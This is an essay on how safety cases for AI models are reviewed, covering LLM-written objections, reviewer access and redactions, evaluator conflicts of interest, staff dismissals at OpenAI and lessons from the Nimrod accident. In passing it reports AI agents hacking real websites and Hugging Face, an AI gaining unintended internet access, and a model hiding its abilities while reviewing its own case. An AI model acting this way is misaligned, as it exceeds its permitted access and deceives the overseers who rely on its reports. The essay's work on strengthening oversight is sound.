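In November 2025, Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to review four published GSN cases, supplied as structured text. The models checked whether each case was comprehensible, correctly formed and clearly expressed, and whether anything defeated its argument. With three prompt styles and five repetitions, this produced 960 reviews.

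The models also rated the cases from 1 (no changes needed) to 5 (totally flawed). Their average ratings all fell between 2.5 and 3.75, but they hardly agreed on individual cases, with multi-rater kappa ranging from −0.16 to 0.15.

After agreeing on guidelines with a colleague, one of the researchers then graded all 960 reviews on scales where 1 is best. DeepSeek-R1 did best, with an overall average of 1.95 when it had step-by-step instructions and a sample review. GPT-4o did worst, with 3.59 when it had neither. For the part of the review that looked for defeaters, detailed instructions brought the models' informativeness scores to between 1.1 and 1.7, but their usefulness scores were worse, between 2.7 and 3.55. As in Viger's study, the models were better at writing detailed objections than ones an engineer could use.

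In an example that Yu and colleagues reproduce, DeepSeek-R1 reviewed the case for a self-driving system and objected that certain test logs may not support two of the case's claims if they do not cover the system's design and operation comprehensively. The objection identifies the evidence and both claims but gives no reason to think that the logs are incomplete, so it is little better than "unless it does not work".

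Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of the faults in each case, so they could not calculate how many the models missed. Duplicate labels were a partial exception. Some of the cases used the same label for several elements, and the models consistently found at least half of these duplicates but not always all of them. Because two goals in a case for a drug-infusion pump were both labelled G3, Gemini 2.0 Flash objected that neither had any support, although one did. The models also objected to valid references to outside documents that they had not been given.

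### Finding an objection and judging a reply

A model can do three quite different things for a reviewer, and success at one is weak evidence about the others. These experiments are easy to confuse because they all involve a model and a list of objections.

| Task | Example from the case for M | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Find an objection that experts have already listed | Given the logs, raise D1 | More than half found in a test on the Large Hadron Collider |
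| Find a new and valid objection | Notice a flaw that the reviewer missed | Developers confirmed 25% of the 171 in Viger's study, though some may not have been new to them |
| Judge whether a reply is adequate | Notice that R1 used the wrong build | No published test is known |

Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Lehman (2025), included the collider test in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, a survey of 14 works. They describe how a group asked a model for objections to 58 statements and compared its answers with objections that people had written. They point out that the examples in such studies came from papers older than the models' training data, so a model might be repeating what it had read. The examples were also small and academic. They concluded that nobody had yet shown that these tools work.

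A new case would make a better test. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains an AI safety case and a table of more than 40 objections, which came from a brainstorm, from drafting the case and from an earlier list. A researcher could give a model the case without the table and count how many of the objections it found. The model would need to have been trained before the table was published, and even then it may have seen some of the objections from the earlier list. People would also have to judge any objections that were not in the table, since these could be mistaken or could be valid objections that the table missed.

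A researcher could use the nuclear register to test whether a model can judge replies to objections. ONR rejected Hitachi-GE's first reports on the source terms, accepted later ones, and published its reasons both times. The researcher would give the model the objection and one of these reports, and ask whether to close the objection. A model that accepts every confident reply would give the wrong answer for the first reports.

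None of these results shows what the models of late 2026 can do. GPT-4 wrote the objections in Viger's study, and the newest models that Yu and colleagues tested date from the first half of 2025. The follow-up by Rohlinger and colleagues appeared in July 2026, but it graded GPT-4's old objections and collected none from newer models. Current models may well find every duplicate label, but they still can't find D2 in a case that doesn't give the build number.

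### The cost of weak objections

Viger argues in his slides that a model's mistakes are fairly safe when it is used to write objections, because they create false doubt rather than false confidence. A baseless objection leads an engineer to check something that was already fine, whereas a false claim that a car has infrared sensors may lead the engineer to believe that the car can brake safely at night.

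However, checking the objections takes time. If each of the 171 objections took 15 minutes to assess, the whole list would take about 43 hours, or an hour for each objection that the developers confirmed. That time may be well spent if it uncovers a serious flaw in a collider's protection system, but not if it uncovers a missing definition. Graydon and Lehman doubt that models would save much effort, because most of the effort goes into thinking and a model mainly saves typing. They suggest comparing the models with a cheaper alternative, such as giving engineers a checklist of common objections.

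Weak objections can also distort the status of a claim. Under Assurance 2.0, C0 would be unsupported until somebody had dealt with them all. If the team instead counted the share of doubts removed, easy ones from a model could inflate the score. Keeping the model's suggestions in a separate list until a person accepts them would be safer.

A long list of objections can still create false confidence, because it makes a review look thorough. An engineer who has dismissed 128 bad objections may assume that nothing important is missing, or may be too tired to recognise the next good one. This is a reason to use the model after people have written down their own doubts, as the practitioners did.

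### When similar models write, attack and judge

A company could ask one copy of a model to write the safety case, a second to attack it and a third to judge the replies. The copies would share their training and perhaps their mistakes, so the author, reviewer and decision-maker would be less separate than they appear.

Suppose a reviewer misses a certain kind of flaw 30% of the time. Two such reviewers would both miss it 9% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but 30% of the time if they always missed the same flaws. The same doubt about independence applies to the panel of 50 copies of one model in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. In the company's case, the danger would be greatest if it used M itself as a reviewer, because a version of M that was hiding its abilities would then be reviewing the argument that it lacked them.

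The size of this effect in assurance cases is unknown. Models can disagree about whether a case deserves a 2 or a 4 and still all overlook the same missing hazard, so the near-zero agreement between the four models in the study by Yu and colleagues doesn't show that different models have different blind spots. To measure the effect, researchers would have to plant flaws in a case and count the ones that every model missed. Until then, the company should at least use a model from another developer for the attack, and have a person look for objections without seeing either model's list.

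### Who dismissed the objection

If a grading program removes 128 of 171 objections before anyone reads them, nobody has decided that those 128 were wrong. The engineer can say that she never saw them, and the developer can say that the program was only meant to assist her. The Defeater Card has a field for automated tools, but a tool's name doesn't identify anyone responsible for the dismissal. The company also chooses the program and its settings, so it could get rid of objections by choosing a stricter filter.

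Government agencies face a similar problem when they use language models to draft regulations. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) argues that agency staff must review the output rigorously, and that the agency's procedures must ensure they do. For a safety case, this would mean keeping every objection the program rejects and naming a person responsible for the rejections.

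That person might check only a sample of the 128 rejected objections. If 16 of the 128 were valid and she read 20 at random, there would still be about a 5% chance that she found no valid ones. Finding none therefore gives weak assurance if a single lost objection could be as serious as D3. She could instead read every rejected objection to the claims on which C0 most depends, and sample the rest.

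## What the records leave out of a review

Suppose the company has kept a perfect register for model M. It contains D1 (weak testing software hid results from M), D2 (the first rerun used an earlier version) and D3 (two capable human experts scored under 10% on the proxy tasks), with every reply, date and signature. A newcomer could follow each dispute, but she couldn't tell whether the reviewer had read the security experts' report, E2, and found it sound, or had run out of time before opening it, because the register would have no entry for E2 in either case.

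### Objections nobody raised

A complete set of answers shows that the team replied to everything the reviewer asked, but it is weak evidence that the reviewer examined the right parts of the safety case.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report relied partly on the claim that the company monitors logs of its models' actions and would notice serious misbehavior. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, responds that in one evaluation Anthropic's AI had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents it hacked real websites. Anthropic found this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search its records. Before that search, a reviewer could not have told from a register with no objection about internet access whether the test environment was sealed.

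The simplest remedy is a search log, in which the reviewer records which steps she examined, for how long and with what material, even where she found nothing wrong. For M, the entry "E2: not read" would be enough to warn the newcomer.

The company could also measure how well the reviewer searches by planting faults in her copy of the case. If a colleague plants ten and she finds six of them, along with nine real faults, she has probably found about 60% of the real ones, so there are about 15 in total and six still to find. The estimate assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, which may be true of a wrong version number but probably not of a danger that nobody has imagined.

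Mowshowitz suggests a way to test for unforeseen dangers when he criticises the eight pathways to catastrophe in Anthropic's report. He thinks control of eight listed dangers is good evidence about other dangers only if the developer didn't prepare for those eight in particular. He compares them to a held-out test set, the questions researchers keep out of a model's training so they can test it fairly. The company could apply this idea by settling its safeguards first and then asking an outsider who hasn't read the case to list ways M could do harm. If the safeguards already deal with most of her list, they are more likely to deal with dangers nobody listed.

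### Choosing which objections to record

A company can also leave out objections that somebody did raise. Gohar and colleagues use the term "defeater hacking" for strategically omitting, misclassifying or selectively including objections to make a case look more robust than it is. They admit that their cards don't remove this risk. It can also happen without dishonesty, when a team spends its time on small problems and overlooks the systemic ones.

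The team could leave D3 out of the register because the reviewer mentioned it only in a meeting, file it as a query about how hard the proxy tasks are, or hide it among 40 trivial objections. In the first and third cases, a reader would find nothing false in the register.

The best protection against omissions is for the reviewer to number her own objections and publish her list separately, so that an omission shows up as a missing number. She should also set the severity of each objection, with space for the team to disagree. Gohar and colleagues consider reasons especially important when someone dismisses an objection, because rejected arguments can be as informative to an auditor as accepted ones. None of this helps when an employee decides not to raise an objection.

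### What reviewers could not see, verify or publish

In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review. According to CNA, a Singaporean news channel, the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises.

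OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received only a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had redacted. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A register like the company's would list those findings as answered but not closed.

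Other reviews have told readers more about what was redacted. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined how OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face that July. Their report opens by stating that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a similar statement. Readers who trust the reviewers can therefore assume that the published reasoning in these reports is nearly complete, which they cannot assume about the pilot. METR and Redwood said, however, that they expected more transparency in future.

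A redaction statement covers only what the reviewers saw. For the Hugging Face investigation, METR (2026) discloses that OpenAI set the period in scope, from 26 June to 13 July, and that nearly all the transcripts the team read dated from 7 July or later. The team had planned two days on site and eventually had six. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", as quoted by Mother Jones. These disclosures are among the most useful parts of the report, even though they make it look weaker, because they show readers where the investigators could have missed an important fact.

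The time reviewers have also matters. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes a disclosure by SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release but gave it four. The disclosure standard that SecureBio follows says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work, so a lack of objections from it would mean less than if it had had a month.

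Apollo Research can publish some information from employees only if OpenAI attests to it, but Apollo has negotiated a partial remedy. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, if OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose this and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions and how redactions affect them. Readers would still not have the information, but they would know it was missing and which conclusion to doubt.

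Reviewers could also publish both what they asked for and what they got. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's new assignment is narrower than the assessment METR had proposed in October. Readers can compare the two because METR published its proposal.

### Who pays the reviewer

In September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside reviewer with access similar to an employee's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. According to NPR, their press releases about the evaluation did not mention the possible conflict of interest. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should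 not do other significant business with the companies they assess.

METR doesn't take payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed other ties to them. The companies let it work with unreleased models and use their products without paying for all the computing power, which METR says gives it an incentive to keep the relationship "cordial". It shares a research centre with some AI company employees, and some of its people on one project had close personal relationships with such employees. METR worked unpaid on its summary on Claude Opus 5.5, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version.

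A reviewer who worries about losing future access may soften a sentence before the developer sees it, and the change would not appear in any redaction statement. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* raised the problem of access, arguing that the report could not be called independent because OpenAI could redact it, refuse future access and stop providing free computing. The concern about future access is valid, but the conclusion goes too far, since the report revealed how large the attack was and how badly the agents had behaved, which OpenAI had little reason to welcome.

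Reviewers without any ties would be hard to find. Robin Bloomfield told NPR that reviewers need expertise, which probably means that their careers have crossed with those of the people they review. He himself reviewed DeepMind's safety case with a method he helped to create. A ban on all personal ties would exclude many qualified reviewers. Far fewer would be excluded if the ban covered only other commercial business with the developer, and this would remove a conflict of interest that disclosure leaves in place.

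### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. According to their letter to the company's safety bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, Balesni was also involved in the investigation, and Wang had helped to lead OpenAI's safety cases programme.

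*OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes a post in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

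Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing company secrets. Wang's case concerned access to an executive's email, and she said she had asked the IT department to remove that access. According to the letter, she reported the problem within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. All three said that they had acted within the company's norms and that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

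OpenAI gave a different account in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said that a thorough investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described, and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds OpenAI's claim that the three violated policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluation group. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

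Later that month Punto Informatico, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported OpenAI's claim that the three had shared sensitive information with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, through disappearing Signal messages. Greenblatt denied receiving sensitive information from Korbak or Balesni, or passing any to the press. OpenAI has kept the details of its investigation private, and the three say they never received a written explanation, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

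The dispute matters to readers of reviews under either account. If employees now think they could lose their jobs for answering frankly, a reviewer may hear less without knowing it. If staff and investigators used disappearing messages, some of the questions and answers behind a published review no longer exist. In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. Written rules, with a shared channel that keeps copies, would help in both situations.

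### Whether the review changed the decision

A record of objections and replies seldom shows whether the developer would have acted differently without the review. METR reviewed the reports on Claude Opus 4.6 after the model was released, so it could not have affected the decision to release it. After the OpenAI pilot, the company said the findings had "helped strengthen safeguards", but the public summary is too general for readers to tell which safeguards were strengthened or by how much.

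Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points in its August report but keeps its conclusions. For example, Anthropic accepts that many of its claims would fail if its models could do harmful things without leaving visible traces, and that it may be wrong about whether they can.

In this instance, though, the uncertainty affected the rating. Anthropic's claims implied that the risk was very low, but Anthropic was less certain than before and so rated the risk as low. It published both ratings, so readers can see the effect of the doubt more easily than in most reviews.

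The company could do something similar for M. Before the review, it would write down what it intends to do, such as giving M to all staff, and what would change its mind. Afterwards, the decision-maker would record the decision and name the objections that changed the plan. A company could abuse this by announcing a more ambitious plan than it wants and then appearing to give way. This would be harder if the plan had to match the budget and contracts the company had already approved.

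### A judgement about the whole case

A reviewer may accept every step of a case and still distrust the whole. METR's February review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report listed 15 minor issues, each of which METR considered very unlikely to change the conclusion. Suppose each had a 3% chance of doing so, and the issues were independent. The chance that at least one would change the conclusion is

1 − 0.97^15 ≈ 37%.

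The invented 3% may be far too high, but the example shows why a list of minor issues can support a major doubt. METR addresses this problem by stating whether it agrees with the report's overall conclusion. Defeater Cards don't include an overall judgment like this, because each card covers one objection.

Other doubts about a case as a whole have no obvious place in the records either. For example, METR became slightly suspicious of Anthropic's other experiments after learning of problems with one. A case can also give a minor hazard, such as a loose handrail, as much space as a fatal one. A reviewer can't attach this fault to any one claim, because each claim may be correct.

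The best available remedy is for each reviewer to write and sign a short opinion before the reviewers compare notes. Each reviewer should give the main reason for the opinion and note which parts come from the developer's argument and which from what the reviewer already knew. For M, one reviewer might write that she rejects C0 because of D3, and another that he accepts C1 and C2 but doubts the team's competence.

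### Cases that go out of date

The company gave C0 a six-month limit because people keep finding better ways to use existing models. Suppose there is a 5% chance every two weeks that someone finds a way to make M dangerous. The chance that this happens at least once in the 13 two-week periods before C0 expires is about 49%. If it did, the case would be wrong before its expiry date, and the company would see no change in its own system.

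Published reviews have a similar delay. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it, and the public read about it in late October. Anthropic's August report covers events up to 15 July. Mowshowitz comments that a one-month gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

An incident at another developer can justify revisiting a safety case as much as a new model can. After the events at OpenAI, Anthropic searched its old evaluation logs. To reopen a safety case, it would also have to find every claim that relied on a sealed test environment and treat each one as unsupported until someone checked it.

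A developer can prepare for this by listing the outside events that should reopen a claim. Gohar and colleagues observe that current methods usually have no way to revisit a speculative objection when conditions change. For M, the list could include any published report of an escape by a similar model and name an employee to watch for such reports. Without a named employee, an escape could happen without anyone checking the list.

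### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod case shows what can go wrong when the people who produce a safety case don't expect to learn anything from it. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The defence manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the aircraft's safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to an extract from Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the same review, quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

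Haddon-Cave found that the case was full of errors and missed the key dangers. He called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". He thought the underlying problem was a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his conclusion that the work therefore became a paperwork exercise and that the best opportunity to prevent the accident was lost.

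In a speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the military's system of safety cases had lost its way. Its shortcomings included great length, obscure language, little input from operators, no attention to the age of equipment, and audits that checked only the process. Better records could expose some of these. For example, a list of contributors would show that few operators had taken part. But it's hard to think of a field that would show that the people who wrote the Nimrod case already believed the aircraft was safe. That case also had an independent adviser, so an entry under "independent review" would have been reassuring.

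MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the accident to illustrate a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it safe. It also reports that Haddon-Cave named safety cases among the main causes of the loss. The extracts from his review support a narrower conclusion, that a good safety case might have prevented the accident and this one did not. He recommended renaming the documents "Risk Cases", which would make little sense if he wanted to abolish them.

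A new name might remind authors to look for danger, but it wouldn't change what a contractor gets paid for. A stronger remedy is a reader with the authority to reject the document and the time to inspect the aircraft. An outside reviewer of an AI developer usually lacks both and could easily miss a similar assumption that a model is safe because earlier ones were. According to ITPro, California's attorney general has alleged in a lawsuit that OpenAI's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Unlike a court, a reviewer who receives only the safety case can't demand internal messages to test such a claim.

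### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the method itself encourages this kind of failure. Her paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016) explains that certification usually depends on whether a system reduces the risk of particular losses to an acceptable level, but regulators differ greatly in how they decide this and what evidence they require. Her main objection to safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), a guide to the method, notes that her criticisms echo Haddon-Cave's.

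Her argument also applies to the person who reads the case. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised her view that a safety case draws the regulator into the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when the regulator should act as an adversary. If that is right, adding a reviewer doesn't fully correct the author's bias. Hobbs (2015) reports in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias.

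Defenders of safety cases have given several replies, which address different points. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* defends the British offshore regime that followed the Piper Alpha disaster. Wilkinson says Lord Cullen's inquiry added safety cases because prescriptive rules alone would not have been enough, not to save money or for political reasons. He argues that rules could not have kept up with changes in technology, and that the new regime made operators take more responsibility for their risks. This defends the motives behind the regime well, but a method adopted for good reasons can still bias the people who use it.

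Peter Ladkin, replying to Rae on the mailing list, asked why civil aviation didn't suffer badly from the same bias. He pointed to designated engineering representatives, who approve aircraft designs on behalf of the American regulator and often work for the manufacturer. One participant in a related discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reported that companies present the same arguments for the same equipment under both kinds of regime, and that assessors approach them in the same way. The participant saw no sign of systematic bias. This experience is useful, but assessors who shared a bias might not notice it in one another.

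The same writer did see bias in a software standard that accepts previously used software as "proven in use" on what he considered weak documentation. The Nimrod team similarly relied on 30 years of flying, but here the weakness comes from a rule in a standard. Another message, in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), accepts that safety cases may lead people to call unsafe systems safe more often than prescribed measures do, at least in the American oil industry. It objects to calling the cause "confirmation bias", but that dispute matters less than whether the effect exists.

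Habli, Alexander and Hawkins give the most balanced reply. They accept the risk of confirmation bias as a credible objection, but say that some other criticisms rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. In many proposals for AI, however, developers do start the safety case once the model is finished. By then they have spent the money and want to release the model, so Leveson's criticism seems to apply more strongly to those cases than to a well-run railway safety case.

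Recording objections and writing counter-cases are meant to reduce this bias by making someone argue the other side. They should help an author who would otherwise never look for contrary evidence. But if the same team chooses the objections, writes the replies and decides when to stop, the bias may affect those choices instead.

### Evidence that safety cases work

The dispute has lasted partly because there is so little evidence about results. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) found that researchers knew little about what safety experts thought of the method's benefits and difficulties. *Safety cases for frontier AI* acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though it says practitioners mostly consider them effective. Practitioners' opinions are some evidence, but they can be mistaken, as the Nimrod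 team's favourable opinion of its aircraft was.

Habli and colleagues reply that the same questions, whether an activity is effective and whether it is worth the cost, apply to every safety activity and have mostly gone unanswered. The reply is fair, since a regulator who abandoned safety cases would have to choose an alternative that may be no better tested, but it doesn't show that safety cases work.

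A study of accidents would need an enormous amount of data. Suppose that systems without safety cases have one serious accident in every 100 years of operation, and that safety cases would halve this rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance, researchers would need roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 + 0.005) / (0.01 − 0.005)² ≈ 4,700

years of operation in each group. That is 470 systems for ten years, and then the same again without safety cases. The groups would also differ in other ways, because regulators tend to require safety cases where the danger is greatest. A comparison of the North Sea before and after Piper Alpha would have a similar problem, since everyone in the industry was determined to prevent another disaster.

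Researchers could more easily test whether structured review helps people find flaws. Suppose reviewers find 45% of planted flaws when they read a case in their usual way and 60% when they use a structured method. By a similar calculation, each group would need about 170 attempts to find a flaw, for example 17 reviewers looking for ten flaws each. The real number would be somewhat higher, because one reviewer's successes are not independent of each other.

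This is a modest experiment, but proponents of new methods have mostly published worked examples rather than experiments. Graydon and Holloway criticized techniques for measuring confidence on these grounds in 2016, and the same criticism applies to the Defeater Card, which still has no user study. The outside review of DeepMind's case had no comparison group.

### What better fields could mend

The company could easily fix some of these omissions by adding one page about the review as a whole to its register for M. The table gives hypothetical entries for that page, along with a problem that would remain even if every entry were accurate.

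| Field | Entry for M | Fault that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Steps examined | E1, C1 and C2 read in full; E2 not read | A danger that nobody thought to look for |
| Reviewer's own list | D1 to D4, all in the register | An objection that an employee was afraid to raise |
| Material requested and refused | M's training records | The reviewer still hasn't seen them |
| Fixes verified | New testing software not inspected | The software may still cut off results |
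| Payment, ties and editing rights | Company pays; no other business; company may correct factual errors | The reviewer hopes for more work |
| Decision before and after | Before: all staff. After: security team only, because of D3 | The company may never have wanted the first option |
| Overall opinion | C0 not established while D3 is open | The reviewer may be wrong |
| Expiry | Six months, any change to M or T, or an escape by a similar model | Nobody may be watching for an escape |

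The first four fields would help a later reader most, because they show whether the reviewer checked something and found nothing or nobody checked it. They also take little effort to fill in, since the reviewer already knows what to write. The company should let her publish the page without its approval, because it could otherwise remove the entry about the training records.

The remaining faults mostly concern power and motive. If the company refuses to release M's training records, the reviewer can record the refusal so that readers know to be careful, but only someone with authority over the company can force the release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" over their evaluators. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Employees who answer a reviewer's questions would also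 need protection, and the reviewer would need an income that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.
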